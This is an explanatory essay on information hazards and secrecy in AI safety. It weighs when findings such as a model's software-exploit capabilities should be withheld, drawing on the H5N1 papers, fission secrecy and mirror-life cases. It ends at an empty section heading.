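# Information Hazards, Secrecy and Public Deliberation about AI Safety

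## What information hazards are and why they obstruct public debate

An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. In artificial intelligence (AI) safety, people use the term mostly for facts that could help someone do serious harm, such as what an AI model can do in an attack or where its safeguards are weak. Citizens and legislators often need those same facts to decide how to govern the technology.

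On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that was unusually good at breaking into software, and declined to release it to the public. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser. They withheld the details because over 99 percent of the flaws it had found still had no fix. The best evidence that such a flaw is real is a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in, with instructions for running it. The file that proves the problem to a software maintainer would also give an attacker a way in.

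Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify", and offered partial substitutes. Contractors checked 198 of the model's reports by hand and gave the flaw the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of them. The team also published hashes, short fingerprints computed from the hidden documents, so that readers could later confirm that nobody had altered the documents. Neither measure let outsiders check the hidden claims in April, and experts disagreed about what the announcement meant. In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, reported that many colleagues thought it "pretty much more of the same". The wait for evidence has been long. By 2 November, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), the company had reported 5,087 flaws found by its models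 to the software's maintainers and knew of fixes for 629, about one in eight.

### Bostrom's definition and four types of hazard

The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the actual or potential spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes lies and errors, however harmful.

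Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* corrects two common misreadings of the term. The hazards that matter most harm other people, not just whoever has the knowledge, as when someone learns the ending of a film. A hazard is also a risk, so a paper on a worrying technology can pose one even if the technology later turns out to be safe. The guide advises using the label only when there is a specific reason to suspect harm, and not applying it to the whole of biology. Even a well-founded label doesn't settle whether to share the information, because Bostrom expressly declines to weigh the harms of information against its benefits.

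Bostrom classifies information hazards partly by how the information is communicated. Four of these types matter for AI, and each can be illustrated with a harmless example from a school.

- **Data hazard.** The danger lies in specific details, such as the answer key to Friday's exam.
- **Idea hazard.** A general idea is enough. A pupil who hears only that the teacher reuses old papers can work out the rest.
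- **Attention hazard.** Everybody knows that the side gate doesn't lock, and nobody thinks about it until the head teacher reads out a warning about the side gate in assembly.
- **Template hazard.** People copy an example without needing instructions. One boy gets out of the cross-country run with a convincing limp, and the next week there are five limps.

Bostrom gives the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen as an example of a data hazard, and the thought of building a bomb from nuclear fission as an example of an idea hazard. He notes that merely demonstrating such a weapon can encourage others to try to build one.

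The distinction matters because deleting details mainly reduces data hazards. Criminals and rival states would still have learned from Anthropic's announcement that a language model could do this kind of work, even if every technical passage had been removed. Procedures can be sensitive too. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes testing for dangerous capabilities as a shared interest of competitors, but cautions that methods for eliciting *more* dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. Secrecy can also backfire, because an adversary who notices it may conclude that the secret is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

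### What developers and governments hold back

Disputes over AI secrecy often involve dangerous-capability findings, security measures and misuse pathways. The public's interest in disclosure and the benefit to attackers are different for each.

A dangerous-capability finding is a test result showing how far a model can help with a seriously harmful act, or carry it out. A citizen would want to know what the model did, how hard the test was, and how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do with a search engine. Researchers call that addition uplift. An attacker learns from the result alone that the method is worth trying, though this is a modest gain once other systems have shown the same thing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that developers can publish general details about risks without undermining security, especially when other systems have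 already shown the same capability.

A test result alone can mislead, though. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had early access to Mythos, found that the model succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73 percent of the time, but also disclosed that the model had faced almost no defences. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this in Scientific American to a footballer scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. Disclosing the test conditions helped the public a good deal while hardly helping attackers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that full test transcripts help outside evaluators confirm results and catch bad methods, but may also reveal hazardous information. The US government has reportedly gone much further than withholding transcripts. Hsiao (2026),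 in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, describes an order to a testing body affiliated with the Commerce Department to stop publishing any reports on the capabilities of leading models.

A model's security measures include filters that block dangerous requests, checks on who is using the system, and protection of the model's weights, the file of numbers that a thief could copy and use to run the model without the filters. The public would want to know whether these defences hold, who has tried to break them and what happened, but publishing this information would also show attackers where the gaps are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how developers safeguard and evaluate most advanced models, particularly those that companies use only internally.

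Biologists have met the same problem. Companies that make DNA to order run software that checks each order for dangerous sequences. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* recounts how two of the company's scientists, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, used AI tools to redesign a known toxin on a computer and found that the new sequences passed the existing checks. People who rely on the screening have good reason to want to know this, but the same information could help a poisoner. Jacob Beal, an engineer who joined the effort, asked, "Who can we safely tell?" The group worked confidentially with DNA companies, developed better detection, and published its results in October 2025. A weakness is much safer to discuss once there is a working fix, which is one reason secrecy about defences can often be temporary.

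A misuse pathway is the sequence of steps by which someone could use a model's capability to cause harm. The interests of sceptical citizens and would-be attackers overlap most here. A sceptical citizen wants to see whether each step can lead to the next, since a model may give flawless advice on one step while the attacker still lacks the equipment for the next. But an account detailed enough to satisfy the citizen may also give an attacker a plan that identifies the hardest steps.

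*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) asks companies to publish their step-by-step models of each risk with the dangerous parts blacked out. One developer scored 10 percent on this criterion. Its policy set a threshold for "uplift" to people seeking chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but the assessors found no description of how that uplift would lead to harm. Readers cannot tell whether the company is hiding such an analysis or never made one.

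### Other motives for secrecy

The same doubt applies to most withheld material, because organisations have many reasons for secrecy that are unrelated to attackers. Bostrom's vocabulary makes it easier to confuse those reasons with public safety, since his full catalogue includes an "intellectual property hazard" and an "embarrassment hazard". A firm that hides a training method from its competitors could correctly say, in his terms, that it is managing an information hazard. In a debate about public safety, the useful sense is the narrower one of harm to people outside the organisation that holds the information.

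Four motives for secrecy need separate names. The first is protecting trade secrets, which preserve a company's lead over its rivals. The second is avoiding embarrassment over a foolish mistake or a poor result. The third is limiting legal exposure, since a memo showing that managers knew a safeguard had failed might be very useful to someone suing the company but useless to a terrorist. The fourth is diplomatic advantage, because governments may not want a negotiating partner to know how capable their models are.

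Some of these motives are respectable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) lists trade secrets, defence and international negotiations among the accepted grounds for public authorities to withhold documents. But the motives call for different remedies. Companies could, for instance, give commercial information to a regulator in confidence. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, this carries little risk if the government keeps its own systems secure.

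In practice the motives for secrecy mix, and an outsider cannot tell why a particular document was withheld. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that an exception for hazardous findings could become "a cover for selective opacity". The paper proposes that anyone who restricts a document write down who could misuse it, how, and on what scale. A memo withheld only because it is embarrassing would fail that test. Even so, an honest official cannot always give the reason in public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes requests where stating the ground for refusal would reveal the document's contents.

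Self-interest can also lead organisations to raise alarm. Swire argued that security firms and corporate security chiefs have a rational incentive to stress a new development's worst consequences, and Martin remarked that organisations rarely lose money by predicting calamity. Anthropic's claim that Mythos was too dangerous to release therefore deserved some suspicion in April. Later figures support at least the factual core of the claim. Anthropic says that by November external security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the flaws its models reported and judged 94.2 percent of them real. Anthropic had engaged those firms itself, but the hundreds of fixes that maintainers have since released are harder to dismiss.

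### What public deliberation needs

Public deliberation means reaching a collective decision by giving and answering reasons, as well as by counting votes. In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argue that people who impose a decision on others owe them reasons they can understand. Under their definition, as quoted in a review of their book *Why Deliberative Democracy?*, the decision binds everyone for now but stays open to challenge later. Participants therefore need shared evidence, reasons that they can dispute, and a decision that they can revise.

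Secrecy removes the first of these outright for whatever evidence it covers, and damages the second less obviously. A minister can still state a reason ("this model could disable hospitals") and anyone can still question the logic, but nobody outside can test the fact on which the logic rests. Gutmann and Thompson use the example of a government that goes to war for a reason that turns out to be false or deceptive, which throws doubt on its respect for its citizens as well as on the war. Citizens can only make that complaint once they find out. A parliament formally keeps the power to revise a decision, since it can repeal a law whose evidence it never saw, but it has no occasion to do so because no one outside learns that the evidence was weak or that the danger has passed. Anthropic has promised to publish its hidden reports at most 135 days after it notifies whoever is responsible for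 the software, which at least gives outsiders a date by which they can see the evidence.

Secrecy does not always make deliberation worse. James Madison defended the secrecy of the US Constitutional Convention, arguing that members who had not taken public positions felt free to change their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research on central banks which found that publishing the minutes of meetings made expert advisers less willing to dissent. Both examples concern secrecy about who said what. They do not justify hiding the facts under discussion from the people who must live with the result, and the secrets in AI are mostly facts. Thompson has argued that citizens can still debate the rules of secrecy when they cannot see the secrets.

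A mini-public is one way to organise deliberation. A small group of citizens, usually drawn by lot to mirror the population, hears evidence, discusses it and makes recommendations. Members of an ordinary mini-public have no more access to secrets than other citizens, although they could in principle receive access on condition that they keep the information confidential.

For government secrets, the barrier is legal. Governments classify information by formally restricting it to people with a security clearance, a permission that officials grant after a background check. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) quotes the view that physicists, rather than generals, began the secrecy around nuclear research by holding back their own papers. It treats the Atomic Energy Act, the US law on nuclear secrets, as a precedent for AI and suggests that a similar scheme could restrict sensitive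 AI research even in private laboratories.

Part of this has already happened. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up classified testing of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had also not released the voluntary testing framework for the wider scheme, which it completed in August. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials later declined to hand over key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that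 had sued for them.

The claim that secrecy makes expert judgment unavoidable is plausible for the contents of an exploit, because if only insiders can see the evidence, everyone else must either take their word or reject it blindly. The claim is much less plausible for the question of how much risk a society should accept, which secret evidence cannot settle.

The other claim is that secrecy makes expert judgment unaccountable. Decision-makers are accountable when they must explain themselves to someone who can judge the explanation and impose a penalty. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* observes that openness alone does not ensure this. The person or body judging the explanation also need not be the whole public. Patients cannot check a surgeon's decisions during an operation, but a hospital board can review the case afterwards and a court can award damages. Secret AI tests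 would be fully unaccountable only if no disinterested person or body with such powers could see the records.

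## Deciding whether a finding is too dangerous to publish

Most secrets in AI safety begin when a person or small team has a result, suspects it could help an attacker, and must decide what to do with it. Biologists faced this problem before AI researchers did. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argued that the danger of a fact depends on who is likely to use it as well as on the fact itself, so nobody can simply sort knowledge into safe and secret. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. Together, the two papers supply five questions, and their order matters because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary.

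### Five questions to ask in order

The first thing to assess is uplift, the capacity to cause harm that a finding adds beyond what is already widely available. Lewis and colleagues call information high risk only if this uplift is significant. Most attacks need several pieces of knowledge, and the hardest piece to find is the most dangerous to reveal. That piece may be the knack of making a laboratory technique work, which scientists seldom write down, rather than an experimental result. Information is also more useful to attackers if it replaces something they lack, such as money or equipment. Researchers can add to the uplift by demonstrating more than they need to, since a working demonstration may teach attackers more than a theoretical argument would. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* therefore advises people who find a hole in the screening of DNA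 orders to take as few steps as possible towards a real biological hazard. If the uplift is close to zero, researchers can publish without further assessment.

The danger of publishing a finding also depends on who could use it. One person can exploit a flaw in a bank's software, whereas even perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons is useful only to something like a state. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who gain most from publication because they are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it themselves. Lewis and colleagues argue that sharing an easy discovery does little harm when the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, because they probably have it already. Sharing it may do more harm when attackers are numerous and unskilled, since most of them might never have made even an easy discovery on their own.

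Different parts of a publication also help different attackers. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, a new idea mainly helps a strong team that had almost reached it, code helps a weaker team, and a trained model helps people who could not afford to train one. An author who is worried about misuse by amateurs can therefore publish the idea and withhold the code. This works less well than it did in 2020 because an amateur can now ask a language model to write the missing code.

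The next question is what defenders would gain. On this point, the two authors were arguing against much of their own field. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its text-generating model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to produce large amounts of fake news and fake reviews. Critics answered with arguments from computer security, where researchers routinely publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, argued that researchers needed such models to guard against their misuse. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and released it to show that holding it back was futile.

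Shevlane and Dafoe replied that software is unusually easy to defend. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and every user can get it over the internet. Most other vulnerabilities are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Publishing a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. They argued that much AI misuse exploits people's habits rather than code. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and a patch can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases.

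Events only partly support this argument. Some of the most worrying AI findings of 2026 are software flaws, which it treats as the safest kind of finding to disclose. But it assumes that software flaws are repaired quickly, and most of the reported flaws that Anthropic's models found still had no known repair in November. When flaws are found that much faster than they are repaired, disclosing them starts to carry risks like those in the example of the building full of locks.

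Secrecy can also hurt defenders, as it did after two papers in 2013 announced a new type of botulinum toxin. The researchers withheld its genetic sequence because no antitoxin existed. Lewis and colleagues point out that withholding the sequence severely limited how many groups could work on an antitoxin. When other laboratories eventually obtained the bacterium, they found that the toxin was less novel than the papers had claimed and that an existing antitoxin worked against it. Openness would probably have corrected the mistake sooner.

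The case for withholding a finding depends partly on how soon others would discover it. If attackers are a month away from it, secrecy delays them by a month, which may be long enough for a repair. Shevlane and Dafoe reject a different and very common excuse for publishing, that some other researcher will publish soon anyway. Everyone in a field can say this, and if everyone acts on it, nobody ever holds anything back. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest asking what decision one would want the whole field to adopt. This advice is good where researchers can agree on a policy, but much weaker when a rival's paper is about to appear.

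The chance that others will rediscover a finding can be a reason to publish it. In 2001 Australian scientists trying to control mice altered the mousepox virus and found that it killed vaccinated animals. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the result suggested a way round the smallpox vaccine. The Australian government leaned towards publication partly because another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what it could produce.

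The last question is whether researchers can reverse their decision. They can release a withheld paper later, but can't recall it once it is published. Lewis and colleagues argue that uncertainty is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating a hazard tends to do more harm than overestimating it. That favours waiting in doubtful cases. But waiting can also do irreversible harm if people die of something that a published warning would have prevented. Imposing secrecy late can be worse than not imposing it at all, because a public dispute over a paper draws attention to it and shows attackers which methods the experts fear. The best time to ask all five questions is before the experiment.

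### A worked example

The answers can go into a sum. The example below is invented, and so are its figures.

Suppose a research group discovers that a widely available language model can find a weakness in a common hospital infusion pump, which feeds drugs into a patient's vein. The group could say nothing, publish, or privately warn the manufacturer and the hospitals. It estimates that publishing would lead to 2 deaths through attacks on the pumps but save 3 lives by making hospitals hurry to repair them, a net gain of 1 life over saying nothing. A private warning would save only 2.4 lives, because some hospitals would miss it or fail to act on it, but it would lead to only 0.2 deaths, a net gain of 2.2 lives. On these figures, the group should give the private warning.

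The figures for lives are expected values, meaning the deaths in each possible outcome are multiplied by that outcome's probability and added together. The 0.2 could represent a one-in-ten chance that the private warning leaks and causes as much harm as publication would. If the chance of a leak stays at one in ten, the ranking changes with the other inputs as follows.

| What changes | Net gain from publishing | Net gain from a private warning |
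|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 − 2 = 1 | 2.4 − 0.2 = 2.2 |
| Attackers already know most of it, so publication costs only 0.5 | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 2.4 − 0.05 = 2.35 |
| The private warning does half as much good | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1.2 − 0.2 = 1 |
| Publication adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack that kills 5,000 | 3 − 7 = −4 | 2.4 − 0.7 = 1.7 |

Publishing is the better choice if expected deaths from misuse fall below about 0.67, or if the private channel works badly enough. The bottom row shows how a small chance of disaster can outweigh everything else. Lewis and colleagues distinguish between their cases in the same way. The worst plausible use of the botulinum result was a new terrorist weapon, while the worst use of the mousepox result was the release of a smallpox that vaccines could not stop, so the case for publishing the mousepox paper had to be much stronger.

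The decision whether to publish relies on guesses, usually made by people with a stake in the answer. Academics have a reason to publish because universities seldom grant tenure for unpublished papers. A company may have equally strong reasons to withhold findings about its own product.

The sum also omits what the public loses by not knowing. Shevlane and Dafoe leave such losses out on purpose, listing "greater civilian control and involvement in science" among the benefits that their framework does not weigh, and they warn against using it as the sole basis for a decision. In the invented case, patients who don't know about the weakness can't ask whether their hospital has repaired its pumps, and legislators voting on rules for language models don't learn that one of them found the weakness. Nobody can credibly convert these losses into lives, but the private warning comes out 1.2 lives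 ahead of publication, so anyone who still wants to publish at once must think that public knowledge is worth more than that. A later report, or one without the dangerous details, might recover much of the loss while putting fewer lives at risk.

### When several people hold the same finding

One group's careful sum settles little if nine other groups have made the same discovery. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why. Suppose that publication would do more harm than good, that ten holders each judge the matter independently, and that each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60 percent. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore about 40 percent. For any number of holders *N* and any individual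 chance of error *p*, it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It can arise when no holder is selfish, reckless or biased. Even if their errors are balanced between optimism and caution, the most optimistic holder decides for everyone. In the paper's model, each agent estimates the value of an action with a random error that follows a bell curve. If the true value is one standard deviation below zero, a lone agent wrongly goes ahead about 16 percent of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does is about 50 percent.

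The result depends on the errors being independent. Ten laboratories that rely on the same data and advisers will tend to make the same mistake, which lowers the 40 percent towards 5 but leaves nobody to object when they are wrong.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the effect. The holders could talk to each other, although this may spread the dangerous information. A holder who can't consult anyone can consider what being the only one in favour would imply, and require a larger apparent benefit before acting. The holders could also vote. In the example of ten holders, at least six would have to make the same mistake for a majority to favour publication, and the chance of that is less than three in a million if their errors are independent.

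Requiring everyone to agree before a finding is published would be a poor substitute for a majority vote, because a single mistaken objection could block publication. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the problem with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld promises to release the god Baldr if every thing in the world weeps for him. Everything weeps except one giantess, so Baldr is not released. Suppose that publication would do good, and that each of ten people who know of the finding has a 5 percent chance of wrongly objecting. If any one objection is enough to stop publication, the chance that the finding stays secret is about 40 percent. A company that requires approval from its security team, its lawyers and its press office, among others, is prone to this kind of error.

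Majority voting can also keep information from the public that it needs for debate. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War that exposed how badly the war was going. Most officials with access to the study presumably opposed leaking it, so a vote among them would have kept it secret. Bostrom and colleagues offer several replies, including that successful leaks may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that the voters could perhaps include outsiders whom the decision affects. Including outsiders would be hard, since they can't judge a document they haven't read. But a vote among insiders alone is biased towards secrecy, because most of them were chosen for their discretion.

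### The bird flu papers

In 2011 and 2012 scientists and governments had to decide, in public, whether two papers on H5N1 were too dangerous to publish. H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but had killed about 60 percent of those known to have caught it. The true death rate may be lower, since that figure omits people who never saw a doctor (Holtcamp 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*). Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had each produced altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Nobody had known whether H5N1 could spread that way among mammals. The findings were evidence that a pandemic was possible, but the papers also described how to make the viruses.

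US officials sent both papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts with security clearances. The board could give advice but could not forbid publication. In December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* print the general result and leave out the methods and details that would let someone repeat the work. Board members called this an "unprecedented recommendation for work in the life sciences" in an article that the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints. Both journals delayed publication. Holtcamp reports that the editor of *Science* wanted the government to produce a written plan for giving the missing details to every responsible scientist who asked for them.

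Nobody managed to produce that plan, which would have been the real-life version of the private warning to hospitals. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and the shortened papers under tight security. They agreed that the details would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, but they could not work out how to share them selectively. Someone would have to decide who qualified, some organisation would have to run the scheme, and laboratories around the world would have to keep the material confidential. Some participants added that the deletions would not have worked well anyway, since neither team had used new methods and a knowledgeable scientist could guess what was missing. The group rejected redaction for these two papers and preferred full publication, once experts had reviewed the safety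 of the work and somebody had explained it to the public.

The board met again in private on 29 and 30 March to consider revised papers and hear a classified briefing. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 votes to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out both sides. The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone misuse the work in the near future, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They expected the details to improve the monitoring of wild viruses, and feared that American censorship would damage cooperation with other countries.

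The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper was "immediately and directly enabling", because his viruses seemed to spread between ferrets while remaining about as dangerous as the natural strain. They also doubted the benefits, because they thought existing monitoring could not catch a fast-spreading virus in time and too much attention to the laboratory mutations might distract from those that mattered in nature.

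The eighteen experts who voted had clearances and had read the full text, heard the secret briefing and questioned the authors, yet they split two to one on whether the paper was dangerous. This is a problem for the view that secret evidence leaves the public no choice but to trust the experts, because an outsider who wanted to defer to them would still have had to choose which of them to believe.

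The board's reasons for changing course are also in some dispute. Collins (2012), in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, credited the clarified data and new evidence from the field. Ken Berns, a board member, also gave Holtcamp a more practical reason: "they found out they couldn't make redaction work", and no agency would take the job on. Another member, Michael Osterholm, accused the National Institutes of Health (NIH) of slanting the agenda of the March meeting. CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* records the agency's reply that members had received a draft agenda in advance and that its staff could find no comments from him. The charge remains unproven, but NIH had funded both studies and was also managing their review, which invited the suspicion.

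Collins announced in April that the US government accepted the board's advice. The Dutch government still required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper to the journal, and granted it that month, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

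The five questions fit the case quite well, and show how much of it was uncertain. On who could use the papers, *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports Fouchier's argument that terrorists had far easier options than modifying bird flu. On rediscovery, Fouchier revealed during the controversy that his mutations and Kawaoka's partly overlapped, which had shocked both men, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012). The overlap suggests that a capable third laboratory might have found these mutations too. On undoing the release, Fouchier had already described his work at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the board saw the manuscript.

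In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days. The pause lasted about a year (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*), and US agencies began to review such research before funding it instead of waiting until a manuscript was ready. Nobody is publicly known to have used the two papers in an attack. That doesn't show the majority was right, because an attack would most likely not have happened even if the risk had been one in a thousand.

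### Silence about fission, publicity about mirror life

Physicists had attempted much broader secrecy some seventy years earlier. Early in 1939, Leo Szilard, who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, urged colleagues not to publish their results on uranium fission because he feared Germany would build an atomic bomb. Several physicists in the United States agreed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris did not, and that one team ended the secrecy in April when it published a measurement suggesting that a chain reaction was possible. Within weeks, scientists in Germany were writing to their government about the military uses of uranium.

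Bostrom and colleagues give Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, as another possible example from that year. He too saw that fission could lead to an explosion, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues in Britain because he believed the Germans were probably working on a bomb. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with setting off the British bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat.

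Secrecy became more widespread in 1940, when American physicists began sending their fission papers to a committee that could ask journals to delay them. The secrecy probably did some good. At Szilard's urging, Enrico Fermi withheld a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists got a discouraging result from their own graphite and relied on heavy water, which was scarce.

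But readers could see that papers on fission had stopped appearing. Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals in a library in Voronezh, partly to see whether anyone had responded to his own work on fission. He found almost nothing on the subject, and nothing from the physicists who had led the field. He concluded that the Americans had made the research secret because they were building a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. Soviet spies had been reporting to Moscow on British bomb research since 1941, but Flerov reached his conclusion without access to their reports.

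The 38 experts who warned of mirror life in December 2024 took the opposite course. Many of the molecules in living things, including DNA and the building blocks of proteins, could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right glove, but life uses only one of them. A mirror bacterium would be made of the reversed forms. None exists, and Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that scientists might be able to make one in 10 to 30 years. The experts published a warning that such bacteria could evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants and spread out of control. The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn* (2024) reported their call for a worldwide halt to research aimed at creating mirror bacteria.

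By the five questions, publishing the warning about mirror bacteria was a reasonable choice. No attacker could use the idea for years. The defenders were largely the scientists and funders who might otherwise have built the bacteria out of curiosity, and they could only refrain if they knew the danger. The risk lay in the idea itself, because a public warning could conceivably encourage somebody to pursue it. Lewis and colleagues record that when Western powers publicly renounced germ weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took it as a sign that the weapons were useful and developed its own. They also report that American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin a bioweapons programme.

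The debate that the 38 wanted took place. In February 2025 nearly 100 experts signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risk. ECOticias lists further meetings that year in Paris and Manchester. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct, with voluntary promises by scientists and funders. The discussion also reached beyond biologists. Vogel's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* describes an October 2025 meeting near the US Capitol that included ethicists and congressional staff.

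Binding rules have been slower to arrive. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, was disappointed that no immediate moratorium followed the warning. Britain's main public research funder had only added the topic to its guidance on research that could be misused. Part of the difficulty is deciding which research to restrict. A brief from the United Nations' scientific advisory board, summarised by United Nations University, rates the risk from individual mirror molecules as low and the risk from self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high, but work on the molecules could bring mirror life closer.

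That work has continued. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) stated in February that scientists had begun early work towards creating mirror bacteria. In March the UN board concluded that the ability to make mirror life was growing and noted, as quoted by BBC Science Focus, that laboratories had already built enzymes that copy mirrored genetic material. In November, Nield's *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a possible way to detect such organisms. That same month, almost two years after the warning, Glickstein was still writing for policymakers who might be new to the subject.

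## Publishing enough for a public judgment without the dangerous details

A team that decides not to publish a finding in full can usually still publish part of it. Partial publication proved unworkable for the bird flu papers, but it is easier with tests of AI models, because a citizen judging whether a model should be on sale seldom needs to be able to repeat the attack.

### A ladder of disclosure

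A tester who has measured a dangerous capability can disclose it in six steps, from saying only that a test was run to publishing the full working details. Each row of the table adds to the disclosures in the rows above it.

| What the tester publishes | What the public can judge | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | Whether anybody checked | Almost nothing |
| The subject: which model and which kind of harm | Who could get hurt, and so who should bear the risk | A hint about where to look |
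| Pass or fail against a threshold | Whether release should wait under the developer's own rules | Knowledge that the model can do it |
| Size and uncertainty of the effect | Whether the risk is acceptable | An estimate of the cost and the chance of success |
| Method and test conditions | Whether to believe the figures | Sometimes, a way to get more out of the model |
| Full working detail | Whether other experts can repeat the result | The attack itself |

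The public gains most from the middle rows, and an attacker gains most from the last. People deciding whether hospitals should accept the risk from a new model want to know how often its attacks succeed, what they cost and who could launch them, but the commands the model typed wouldn't help them decide.

A pass or fail result alone is often too little for the public to judge a model's risk, though. Suppose one model raises an amateur's chance of making a poison from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and another raises it from 10 percent to 20 percent. Both models double the amateur's chances, and both might fail a test for "significant uplift". If 1,000 amateurs try, the first model adds about 0.1 successes and the second adds 100. A tester can publish those figures and their margins of error without describing any chemistry.

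A verdict also depends on how clearly the developer defines the threshold. OpenAI publishes its definition of a "Critical" cyber capability, and one way for a model to meet it is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Readers can therefore debate whether that threshold is right, but most developers give them less detail to assess. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria in December 2025, gave every company less than 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept. Many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" that nobody can measure. If a policy is that vague, readers can't tell whether the company has passed, even if it publishes every test result. The median overall score was 18 percent, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34 percent.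 The study also found that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept its commitments, and that some companies had weakened theirs without publishing a record of the changes.

The ladder works least well for biological and chemical misuse, where a description of the method can contain most of the instructions for causing harm. In these cases, a tester may have to stop after reporting the size of the effect, and readers must then rely on someone who has seen the method.

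### The UK's cyber range report of December 2026

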